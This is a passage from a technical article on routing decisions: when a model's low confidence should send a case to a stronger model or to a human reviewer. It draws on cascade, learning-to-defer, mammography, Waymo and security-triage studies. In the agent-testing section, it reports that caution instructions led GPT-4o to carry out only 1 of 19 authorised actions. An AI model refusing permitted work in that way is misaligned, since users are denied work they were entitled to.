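If the controller has access to the exact probabilities, it may be able to correct for this. In the same calculation, a group that starts at 90% ends at 99.8%, so the groups stay in the same order and a new threshold would be enough. Semantic entropy from ten samples is harder to correct. Before training, all ten answers to a 70/30 question agree about 3% of the time; afterwards they agree about 57% of the time. When all ten agree, the entropy is exactly 0, the same as for questions on which the model is almost always right, so no threshold can separate the two.

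## When does low confidence justify calling a stronger model?

The signals in the previous section all concern the small model's answer. Whether to call the large model also depends on how likely the large model is to be wrong, and the small model's confidence is at best indirect evidence of that. Many systems, known as cascades, still run the small model first and pass a case to the large one whenever the small model's confidence falls below a threshold.

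Such cascades often work well, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, tried to explain why. They took two trained classifiers as given and looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given number of calls to the second. If η₁(x) and η₂(x) are the probabilities that the first and second models are right about input x, the best rule calls the second model when

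η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c,

where c is the price of a call divided by the loss from an error. For the policy assistant, c is 0.5/10, or 0.05, which is the routing rule from the second section in another form. A confidence threshold uses only η₁.

### When confidence gives the right order

Jitkrittum and colleagues compare η₁ and η₂, the probabilities that the small and large models are right on a given question. They prove that calling the large model when η₁ falls below a threshold gives the same trade-off between calls and errors as the best rule if η₁ and η₁ − η₂ rank all questions in the same order. The simplest example is a large model with the same error rate on every question, such as 5%. Calling it then prevents the most errors on the questions where the small model is least likely to be right. If the large model is never wrong, the rule becomes Chow's rule for abstaining, with the penalty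 for a call in place of the penalty for abstaining.

The large model's error probability can also vary between questions, provided that calls still help more when the small model is less confident. Suppose the small model's error probabilities on three questions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the large model's are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.22. Calls then reduce the error probability by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.18. With c at 0.05, the controller should call the large model for the second and third questions, and any threshold between 0.10 and 0.20 on the small model's error probability achieves that. The small model's confidence alone isn't enough to find this range, so a developer has to run both models on past questions.

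### Three conditions under which it fails

Low confidence can select the wrong questions for the second model when that model is a specialist. Suppose the organisation's small model is wrong on 20% of purchasing questions and 30% of travel questions, while its large model is wrong on 2% of purchasing questions and 40% of travel questions. If the two kinds are equally common and the budget covers calls on half of all questions, a confidence threshold sends the travel questions to the large model, and the overall error rate rises from 25% to 30%. Calling the large model on a random half would lower it to 23%, and calling it on the purchasing questions would lower it to 16%.

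Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs. They trained the first model on all 1,000 categories and a larger second model on every dog picture plus a varying share of the other pictures. When that share was 100%, taking the second model's confidence into account hardly improved decisions about when to call it. When the share was 4% or 2%, the improvement was significant, because a threshold on the first model's confidence kept sending pictures of other things to a model trained mostly on dogs.

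Noisy labels cause a different failure, in which the large model does no better than the small one on the cases it receives. Jitkrittum and colleagues assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. Neither model could learn those categories, so the small model was unsure about them and the router called the large model without benefit. The same thing happened on a version of Mini-ImageNet with a label-noise rate of 60%. The policy assistant's contradictory documents have an effect similar to that of noisy labels.

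The third condition is a change in the data between training and use. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two networks on 500 images for each common category and 50 for each rare one, then tested them on the same number of images from every category. The larger network did better on the rare categories, so calling it was most useful for those images, but the small network's confidence did not reliably identify them.

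### Learning to predict the gain

A developer can instead train a predictor of η₂ − η₁. It must use only the first model's output, because running the second model on every case would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images, with three alternative targets:

- whether the second model was right minus whether the first was right, which is 1, 0 or −1;
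- the probability that the second model gave the true label minus the probability that the first gave it;
- the second model's highest class probability, from which the router then subtracts the first model's.

Under all three failure conditions, learned rules for calling the stronger model were more accurate than confidence for the same number of calls, though not at every call rate. When none of those conditions held, confidence did about as well as the learned rules. The paper plots these gains as curves without summary figures, so it is better evidence of when learned rules help than of how much they help.

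The learned rules also have weaknesses. The dog specialist was often highly confident about pictures of other things, so a router that predicts the specialist's confidence may wrongly send it those pictures. When the specialist was also trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network trained on the first target overfitted its training set despite having only two small hidden layers. If the second model's errors can't be predicted at all from the first model's output, the learned rule is close to a confidence threshold.

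Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a learned rule's excess loss is at most twice the root-mean-square error of its predicted gain. If the policy assistant's predictor has an error of 0.05 by this measure, the bound is 1.0, which is a tenth of the loss from a wrong answer and twice the price of a call. The bound is therefore useful only for a very accurate predictor.

### Evidence from language models

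The 2023 experiments used only image classifiers. For language models, Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that shows what a good AUROC leaves out. Let π₁ and π₂ be the accuracies of the two models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own errors, and A₂ the AUROC of that same confidence for the large model's errors. The gain in accuracy over random calls, averaged over all call rates, is

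π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the small model is right on 70% of questions and the large one on 85%, and A₁ is 0.80. If A₂ is 0.55, the average gain is 5.7 percentage points. If A₂ is also 0.80, because both models tend to fail on the same questions, the gain falls to 2.5 points. An evaluation that reports only A₁ would show the same result in both cases.

Bouchard simulated confidence scores for eight models, keeping the AUROC for each model's own errors at 0.90. The simulations ranged from scores that depended only on whether that model was right to scores that mostly reflected how many of the other models got the question wrong.

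| Benchmark | A₂, own errors only | Gain over random calls (points) | A₂, mostly shared difficulty | Gain over random calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

On three of the five benchmarks, a score that was excellent at detecting the small model's errors was worse than choosing questions at random.

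Real scores predict the first model's errors less accurately than the simulated ones, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80. Even so, across nine scores and five benchmarks, the best cascade of at most two models was 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard tested models ranging from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, so the gains may differ for other models.

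In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well low confidence identifies the errors that a larger model corrects. In each of three model families, they paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion, and gave them multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They defined confidence as the gap between the two highest answer probabilities.

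| Task | Mean AUROC for corrected errors | Gain over random calls at a 50% call rate (points) | Questions both models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 | 11–12% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 | 21–28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 | 64–67% |

On the knowledge and reasoning task, the larger models corrected 15–18% of all answers. Perfect selection of calls would have raised accuracy to 33–36%, but selection by confidence reached only 20–25%. The small models were wrong on 63–86% of the fifth of answers they were most confident in, so low confidence did not single out the useful calls. Because the small models answered only 15–21% of these questions correctly overall, the result may apply more to models working far beyond their ability than to reasoning tasks in general.

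The running time of a call also varied. When the cascades called the large model on 50% of inputs, they took between 1% and 32% less time than running it on every input. Hossen and colleagues attribute the smallest savings to the fact that selecting inputs by confidence can send unusually long ones to the large model. A rule with a fixed c overestimates the benefit of those calls.

A single threshold also distributed the calls unevenly between languages. In one setting, the call rates for two languages differed by 30 percentage points. English had an average call rate of 44% when the overall rate was 50%, and giving every language the same rate raised accuracy in English by 1.35 points. Equalising the rates didn't significantly change overall accuracy in seven of nine settings, so a developer can often do it with little loss of accuracy. However, it didn't consistently narrow the differences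 in accuracy between languages.

### Estimating the reducible loss

Peale and colleagues try to estimate, without running a stronger model, how much loss it could remove. Their rule for choosing between answering, routing and abstaining depends on how the true label probabilities vary among questions with the same prediction (see the second section). They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if it forecasts this variation accurately. The forecast's error, ε, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the forecast into the actual distribution.

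The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into bins, for example by predicted label and confidence. Peale and colleagues use ten confidence bins for each label.
2. Collect several independent labels for each input in a calibration set, and store their proportions together with the weak model's prediction.
3. In each bin, calculate the average loss of the weak model's predictions, and the average loss if the label proportions themselves were the predictions. The latter estimates the irreducible loss, and the difference between the two estimates the reducible loss.
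4. For a new input, find its bin and take the step with the lowest estimated cost.

Prices are used only at the end, so the developer can change them without collecting new data or retraining. The regret limit of Bε from the second section holds because, within a bin, the estimated cost of each step is at most Bε/2 from its true average. Choosing the wrong step means overestimating one cost and underestimating another, so the two errors add up to at most Bε. The weak model itself doesn't need to be calibrated.

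The estimates depend heavily on the number of labels per question. Suppose every question in a bin is a true 70/30 case, so calling even an ideal model would save nothing. With one label per question, each case looks clear-cut, and the estimated saving is 3.0. With three labels, the estimate falls to 0.9, but a controller that can only answer or route would still make a call that costs 0.5. With five, it is 0.46, just below the cost of the call. Peale and colleagues recommend a corrected estimator when there are few labels, although their own experiments used the simple averages.

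The choice of bins also matters. If the controller can only answer or route, taking the same step for a whole bin provably adds an average loss of at most half the average absolute deviation of the reducible loss within that bin. For instance, if a call would reduce the loss by 3.0 on half of a bin's questions and by nothing on the rest, the extra loss is at most 0.75. At a price of 0.5 per call, it is 0.25, because half of the calls are wasted. Bins based on features of the input can reduce this extra loss. In one synthetic test, ten bins based on the input worked better than thirty based on the model's predictions.

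The three real datasets had five, at least 47 and 100 human labels per item. The method clearly beat routing by total uncertainty when it used the models as first trained, many of which were badly calibrated. Most of that advantage disappeared after recalibration, as the second section reported, so Peale and colleagues conclude that it came mainly from correcting miscalibration. Comparing the method only with an uncalibrated baseline would therefore have credited the decomposition with a gain that ordinary recalibration can mostly achieve with a single label per item.

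They attribute this to a correlation that also appears in one of their synthetic examples, where the two kinds of loss were highest in the same region and total uncertainty worked almost as well as the full method. So a developer should recalibrate the small model first, and collect several labels per question only if a pilot sample shows that the reducible loss varies among cases with similar total uncertainty.

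### Confidence thresholds and trained routers

Bouchard's experiments directly compare simple confidence scores with trained predictors for routing. The predictors use embeddings (numerical representations of text) of the question and the small model's answer. One version predicts whether the small model is right. Another predicts the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, which is the first target used by Jitkrittum and colleagues. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the best single model within the same budget. The confidence score is based on the average entropy of the next-token probabilities.

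| Benchmark | Confidence | Predictor of correctness | Predictor of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting the gain worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five benchmarks, as the theory suggests, although the two predictors also used different kinds of regression. Predicting the gain did better than plain confidence on three benchmarks and worse on two. Even though the gain is the right target, a predictor of it can still do worse than a ready-made confidence score if the predictor is noisier.

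Other trained routers choose a model before either has answered. RouteLLM, an open-source router, estimates the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) describes this score as trained on preference data and specific to one pair of models. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) says that HybridLLM, another router, needs separate training for each pair. Covering every pair in a pool of eight models would therefore mean training it 28 times.

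These designs place different demands on the developer:

| Router | Data needed | After a change in price | After a change of large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Past cases with both models' results, to set the threshold | Choose a new threshold from the same cases | Run the new model on those cases and reset the threshold |
| Predictor of the gain | More such cases, to train the predictor | Change c | Run the new model and retrain |
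| Predictor of preferences | Comparisons of answers from a strong and a weak model | Choose a new threshold | Retrain, unless the score transfers to the new pair |
| Higher-order calibration | Several independent labels per case | Enter the new price | No change if the new model is close to ideal; otherwise the estimates may not apply |

Peale and colleagues criticise supervised routers for needing retraining when prices change. This is true of routers trained to make a decision at a fixed price, but a predictor of the gain needs only a new value of c. Replacing the large model is harder because the training targets describe the old one. Peale and colleagues mention a later router by Jitkrittum and others that represents each model by a set of features, so that developers can add or remove models without retraining.

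RouteLLM's developers reported that it kept working when they changed both models. However, *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) describes a test of four open-source routers on a new pool of models. RouteLLM sent every task to the cheapest model because its scores, which averaged about 0.78, never crossed the threshold for using a stronger one. The scores may still have ranked the tasks usefully, but with that threshold the router had no effect. Three of the four routers always or almost always chose the same model, and the one that varied its choices most did not have the highest success rate on any of the four benchmarks.

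Larger comparisons also give little reason to assume that training a router helps. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets and finds that most routing methods perform about equally well. Several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, don't reliably beat a simple baseline, and all remain far below perfect selection. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites work showing that trained routers tend to keep choosing the same few models, and that a well-tuned method based on the most similar past questions can match them. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) reports that a comparison by Ramirez and others (2024) found that simple confidence measures routed well compared with trained routers.

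Developers of commercial routers publish little about the signals their routers use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the router in ChatGPT chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on users' choices to switch models and on measured correctness. It didn't mention the smaller model's confidence or give enough detail to show how well the router predicts the benefit of using the stronger model.

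An organisation can test a router on its own questions by running both models on a sample and comparing the router's accuracy with that of calling the stronger model at random equally often. The sample has to be fairly large. If exactly one of the two policies is correct on 10% of questions, a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of about one percentage point for the difference in accuracy, so a true gain of two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points.

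## When does uncertainty justify handing a case to a person?

For the policy assistant, holding a draft for review has an expected loss of 2 + 10h, where h is the reviewer's error probability on that draft. Unlike the large model's error probability, h depends on how many other cases the reviewer has handled that day, because people tire. It also depends on what the screen shows about the draft and how long the reviewer can spend on it. The controller's choice of which drafts to escalate, and how many, therefore changes the h that justified the choice.

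### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer trains a model together with its hand-over rule, using records of what a person decided on the same cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They replaced the fixed penalty for a refusal with the person's own loss on the case:

loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + γ),

where s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the price of the person's time. If the person has the same expected loss on every case, the best rule is Chow's, with a fixed penalty for handing over. Otherwise, the model can specialise in the cases that the person tends to get wrong.

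Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), gave a training method that approaches the best rule as the data grow. The network has one output for each label and one more for "hand over". For a training case with true label y, on which the person chose m, the training loss is

−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(hand over).

The outputs q add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true label probabilities for a request are 0.70 for "permitted" and 0.20 and 0.10 for the other two labels, and the person is right on 95% of such requests. The expected loss is lowest when the four outputs are proportional to 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.95, which makes them 0.36, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.49. "Hand over" has the highest output, so the request goes to the person. If the person were right only 60% of the time, "permitted" would have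 the highest output and the model would answer. In this simplest version, which ignores the cost of a review, the system hands over a case exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best label.

The method requires the person's decision on every training case, but an organisation usually has reviewers' decisions only for the drafts it escalated. The result is also specific to the people in the records, so a new reviewer with different strengths would require new data.

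### When more cases qualify than reviewers can handle

Suppose staff always need an answer, so the controller can only send a draft or escalate it. The drafts' error probabilities again range evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the reviewer gets 5% of drafts wrong. A review has an expected loss of 2.5, so the controller escalates drafts with an error probability above 0.25, which is half of them. On an ordinary day with 100 questions, a reviewer who has time for 50 drafts can keep up.

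Then a change in the travel rules brings in 200 questions, and 100 drafts exceed the threshold. The table compares four ways the day could go.

| Threshold | What the reviewer does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Handles all 100 with the usual care (impossible in the time) | 375 |
| 0.25 | Handles the first 50 to arrive; the controller sends the rest unreviewed | 437.5 |
| 0.25 | Rushes through all 100, and the error rate doubles to 10% | 425 |
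| 0.375 | Handles the 50 drafts most likely to be wrong | 406.25 |

Of the three feasible options, raising the threshold is best. It leads to about three fewer wrong answers than reviewing drafts in order of arrival, for the same amount of work. It is also better than rushing through them, even though the reviewer sees half as many drafts.

If the excess drafts wait instead, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After five busy days, a new draft waits five days for review. The backlog doesn't shrink when the number of questions returns to normal, because 50 new drafts a day take up all the reviewer's time.

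The general rule is to escalate when

10p − 10h − 2 > λ,

where p is the draft's error probability and λ is the saving that the reviewer's time could achieve on the next-best case. On the ordinary day λ is 0, and on the busy day it is 1.25. If drafts take different amounts of time, the controller should compare savings per minute. A review that saves 1.5 in three minutes should come before one that saves 2.0 in ten.

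*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) builds such limits into learning to defer. It divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many each expert can process in each batch. A monthly limit would be too loose for reviewers who can check 50 drafts a day. If 30 drafts exceed the threshold on half the days and 70 on the others, the average is 50, but 20 drafts have no reviewer on each busy day.

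With several reviewers, the controller should also assign a batch of drafts together rather than one at a time. For example, two reviewers might each have time for one more draft. The first has an error probability of 0.02 on draft X and 0.05 on draft Y, and the second has 0.04 on X and 0.20 on Y. If X goes to the first reviewer, who is better at it, Y goes to the second, and the expected errors total 0.22. Swapping the drafts reduces the total to 0.09.

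### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative gave the same explanation to California's Public Utilities Commission.

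According to a later filing to the commission by Waymo (2026), its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, not all of them at dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo vehicles were in the area during those hours, so the figure must refer to stops.

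Even so, at least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

Waymo hasn't published the measure or threshold that triggers a request, so it is unclear whether the vehicles asked for help at the right crossings. But the case shows how a cautious rule can fail when many vehicles follow it at once. A short wait for a reply does little harm, but a vehicle that waits several minutes blocks the crossing. Staffing for the average number of requests doesn't prevent these delays, because a single cause made many vehicles send requests at the same time. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management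 failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how some robotaxis also blocked others. Operators may then need to free certain vehicles first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the vehicles the missing context and reduces the number of requests.

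### Evidence from breast cancer screening

In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a consensus conference follows if either finds something suspicious. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a scheme called decision referral for one of the two radiologists. Software gives each exam a malignancy score from 0 to 1. It classifies exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and the radiologist decides the rest.

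They set the thresholds on separate data and tested the scheme on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. The results below include three of the threshold settings.

| Who decides | Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | Exams the software correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
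| Software | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, with the most automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with less automation | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but in the main setting the two together did better than either alone. This worked because the software did better on exams where its confidence was high, with an AUROC of 0.982 for detecting cancer, compared with 0.951 on all exams.

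The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification and read the remaining exams as they had before. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show what happens to those that both readers miss. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Vara's system in actual use. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every exam. The software tagged the exams it confidently classified as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For exams it classified as highly suspicious, it showed an alert (the "safety net") only after a radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious.

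With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, though that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, and some used it for exams tagged normal and switched to another viewer for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but because the study was observational, the groups may still have differed in other ways.

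The study also shows how much a label can affect the way people read. The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged exams and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. Some of this difference would exist without labels, because suspicious images take longer to read. Radiologists rejected more than half of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, so they did not simply follow the software. A developer who estimates h from reviews without labels may therefore get the wrong value for reviews with them.

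### Risk scores are not uncertainty measures

A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, also used software to decide how many radiologists should read an exam, but it used a risk score, which estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer. An uncertainty measure estimates how likely the software's classification is to be wrong. If the score is an accurate probability, risks of 2% and 98% have the same entropy, 0.14 bits, so decision referral could let the software classify both exams. In MASAI, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read exams with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. Even if the software is confident, a second reader is most useful when cancer is likely, because the first reader could miss it.

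*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest MASAI results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A summary of the trial, epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard double reading, among 105,915 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse but doesn't establish that the software lowered the rate. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload.

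The MASAI trial is good evidence that a programme can spend less of its radiologists' time on low-risk exams, but it didn't test whether uncertainty is a good reason to involve a person. The software also marked suspicious findings in the images, as Lund University notes, so the trial's results don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the triage.

### Security alerts and simulated analysts

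Security analysts make a similar choice when they decide whether to investigate or close a software alert about suspicious network traffic. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared three escalation rules on a public dataset of network records. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, so the best threshold on the probability of an attack is 1/11, or about 0.09. The results below are for a random forest, one of their two models.

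| Escalate when the probability of attack is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| 0.70 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| 0.09, after calibration | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

No analysts took part in the study, and the 0.70 rule only stands in for one who relies too heavily on raw confidence. The study confirms that a threshold derived from the costs works better than two that ignore them, but it can't show how people would react to a confidence display or whether they would tire. Chowdhury and Tanvir leave a study with 40 participants for future work.

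The system also escalates alerts that it labels highly uncertain, with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. This never changes a decision, because the 0.09 rule already escalates every such alert. The cost model sets no limit on analysts' time, although the paper describes alert overload as a central problem. The 0.09 rule gives analysts 33,296 more alerts to investigate than the 0.50 rule does.

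### Asking a person for what is missing

A person can sometimes help without being better at the task, because they know something the system doesn't. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this principle to robots. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot keeps those above a cut-off set by conformal prediction, and asks a person if more than one remains. A robot told to fetch "the bowl" when there are two would ask which one, and the person can answer easily because they know which they meant. The question wastes their time if either bowl would do, and the robot doesn't ask if the model is confident in the wrong one.

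*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, June 2026) proposes that software agents should decide whether to pause based on what the next action requires, regardless of the model's confidence. It distinguishes three kinds of gap. The examples here assume that the policy assistant can cancel purchase orders.

| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a required detail is missing | A staff member asks to cancel "the laptop order" and has two | Ask for the order number |
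| Verification: the agent can't confirm the current state | The purchasing system didn't confirm an earlier cancellation | Check the order's status once, and hand over to a person if it is still unclear |
| Authority: nobody has approved this exact action | The order is ready to cancel, but cancelling incurs a fee | State the action and its consequences, and get explicit approval from a person |

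This makes better use of people than a general confidence threshold, which would send all three cases to the same reviewer or to none. The reviewer can't know which laptop the staff member meant, and a status check needs no person unless it fails.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated tasks from personnel and computer administration. In 120 tasks something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied everything needed. Separate software checked each action before the agent could carry it out. These checks blocked 87.5% to 90.8% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, and let through 18 to 22 of the 24 authorised ones. Written instructions to be careful were less reliable, and reduced the number of authorised actions GPT-4o carried out from 19 to 1.

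The figures for authorised actions are imprecise, because one task changes the rate by about four percentage points. All the tasks are variants of only 24 originals. No person answered the requests for approval, so the test doesn't show how carefully people would read them. The checks also can't detect a mistaken value. If the staff member gives the wrong order number and approves the cancellation, all three checks pass.

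### Are uncertain cases the ones people should see?

The case for escalating uncertain drafts is that reviewers have little time and those drafts probably contain most of the errors. Leibig and colleagues' results support this for mammography. But the benefit of a review depends on how much less likely the person is to make an error than the model, and uncertainty indicates only how likely the model is to make one.

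Some cases that a model is uncertain about are no easier for people. For question A in the second section, where two policy documents contradict each other, a review costs 2 and prevents only 0.5 in expected losses. If such questions are common, a reviewer who receives every case above an uncertainty threshold will spend most of the day on them.

Confident errors are the opposite problem, because an uncertainty threshold never sends them to the reviewer. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams it had tagged normal (13 per 100,000), which was possible only because they still read those exams. In the control group, radiologists working without the software found 25 among 107,164 exams that it also classified as normal (23 per 100,000). Radiologists using the software recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't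 fit one possible explanation for the lower detection rate, that the tag made them less alert. The counts are small, and women weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

But a person might not have caught a confident error either. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 cancers, 26 of which had received the software's lowest score out of ten. Radiologists had detected only 3 of those 26 at screening, and the other 23 were found between screening rounds. Leaving those exams to the software would therefore have missed 3 cancers that radiologists found. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, detection was 17.6% higher with the software than without it when radiologists read every exam. They estimate that it would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the exams tagged normal.

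The safety net in PRAIM suggests another way to choose cases, which is to ask for a second look when a person disagrees with a confident model. Its alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, all from exams that a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious and the software confidently classified as suspicious. This method improves accuracy but doesn't save the time of the first reading, because a person must already have read the case.

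A random audit can reveal confident errors without a review of every case. Suppose the controller sends 800 drafts a week with a reported error probability of 0.02, but 5% of them are wrong. Reviewing a random 40 each week costs 80 and catches about two errors, which saves 20. The audit is a poor way to catch errors, but it measures how often they occur and provides outcomes for drafts that would otherwise have none. One week isn't enough to show that the reported figure is wrong, because 40 drafts would contain about one error if it were right and about two at the true rate. After ten weeks, the audit should have found about 20 errors rather than 8, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which drafts come from the audit, or they may read them less carefully.

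A controller can also escalate cases according to what an error would cost. The purchase-order cancellation in the fourth section had a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 20. A reviewer who is wrong 0.5% of the time reduces this to 7, including the price of the review, saving 13. Reviewing the most doubtful draft answer in the earlier example, which had a 50% chance of error, saves only 2.5. The reviewer should therefore see the cancellation first, even though the model is 98% likely to be right about it. But if the reviewer also picks the wrong order 2% of the time, the review adds its own price without reducing the expected loss from errors.

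## Why can a measure that suited a decision stop suiting it?

In the earlier calculations, the questions staff ask, the model behind the score, the losses and the reviewer's skill were all fixed. In a running system they all change, so a threshold that was right in spring can be wrong by autumn even if nobody has adjusted the controller. Acting on the score can also distort the score itself or the records that developers use to check it.

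### When the questions or the right answers change

Changes in the inputs take two forms, which need different repairs. The mix of questions may change while each kind stays as hard as before. For example, if contractors ask a larger share of the questions, more drafts come from a group on which the model does badly. Or the questions may stay the same while the right answers change. Suppose the organisation lowers its limit on hotel prices, but the search index still holds the old document. The model drafts the old limit as confidently as before and is now wrong every time, but monitoring the questions or the scores would not detect this.

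Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, simulated both forms of change with a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent and accepts only those it is likely to get right. When requests that fitted none of its categories rose to 30% of all requests, its accuracy on accepted requests fell to 75.3%. Weighting the old cases to match the new mix and then resetting the threshold raised this to 93.5%, but the system accepted only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting can't help when the right answers change, because each kind of request is as common as before. For a small change of this kind, recalibrating with fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3% by accepting roughly half as many requests. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system accepted nothing.

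In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty measures under changed inputs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and measured expected calibration error. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the median error across the distortions on CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049, but the error was still 0.180 or more in the worst quarter of cases. An ensemble of ten networks did better, with a median error of 0.037 and an error of 0.110 or more in the worst quarter. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling gave a higher median error than no correction (0.113 compared with 0.097).

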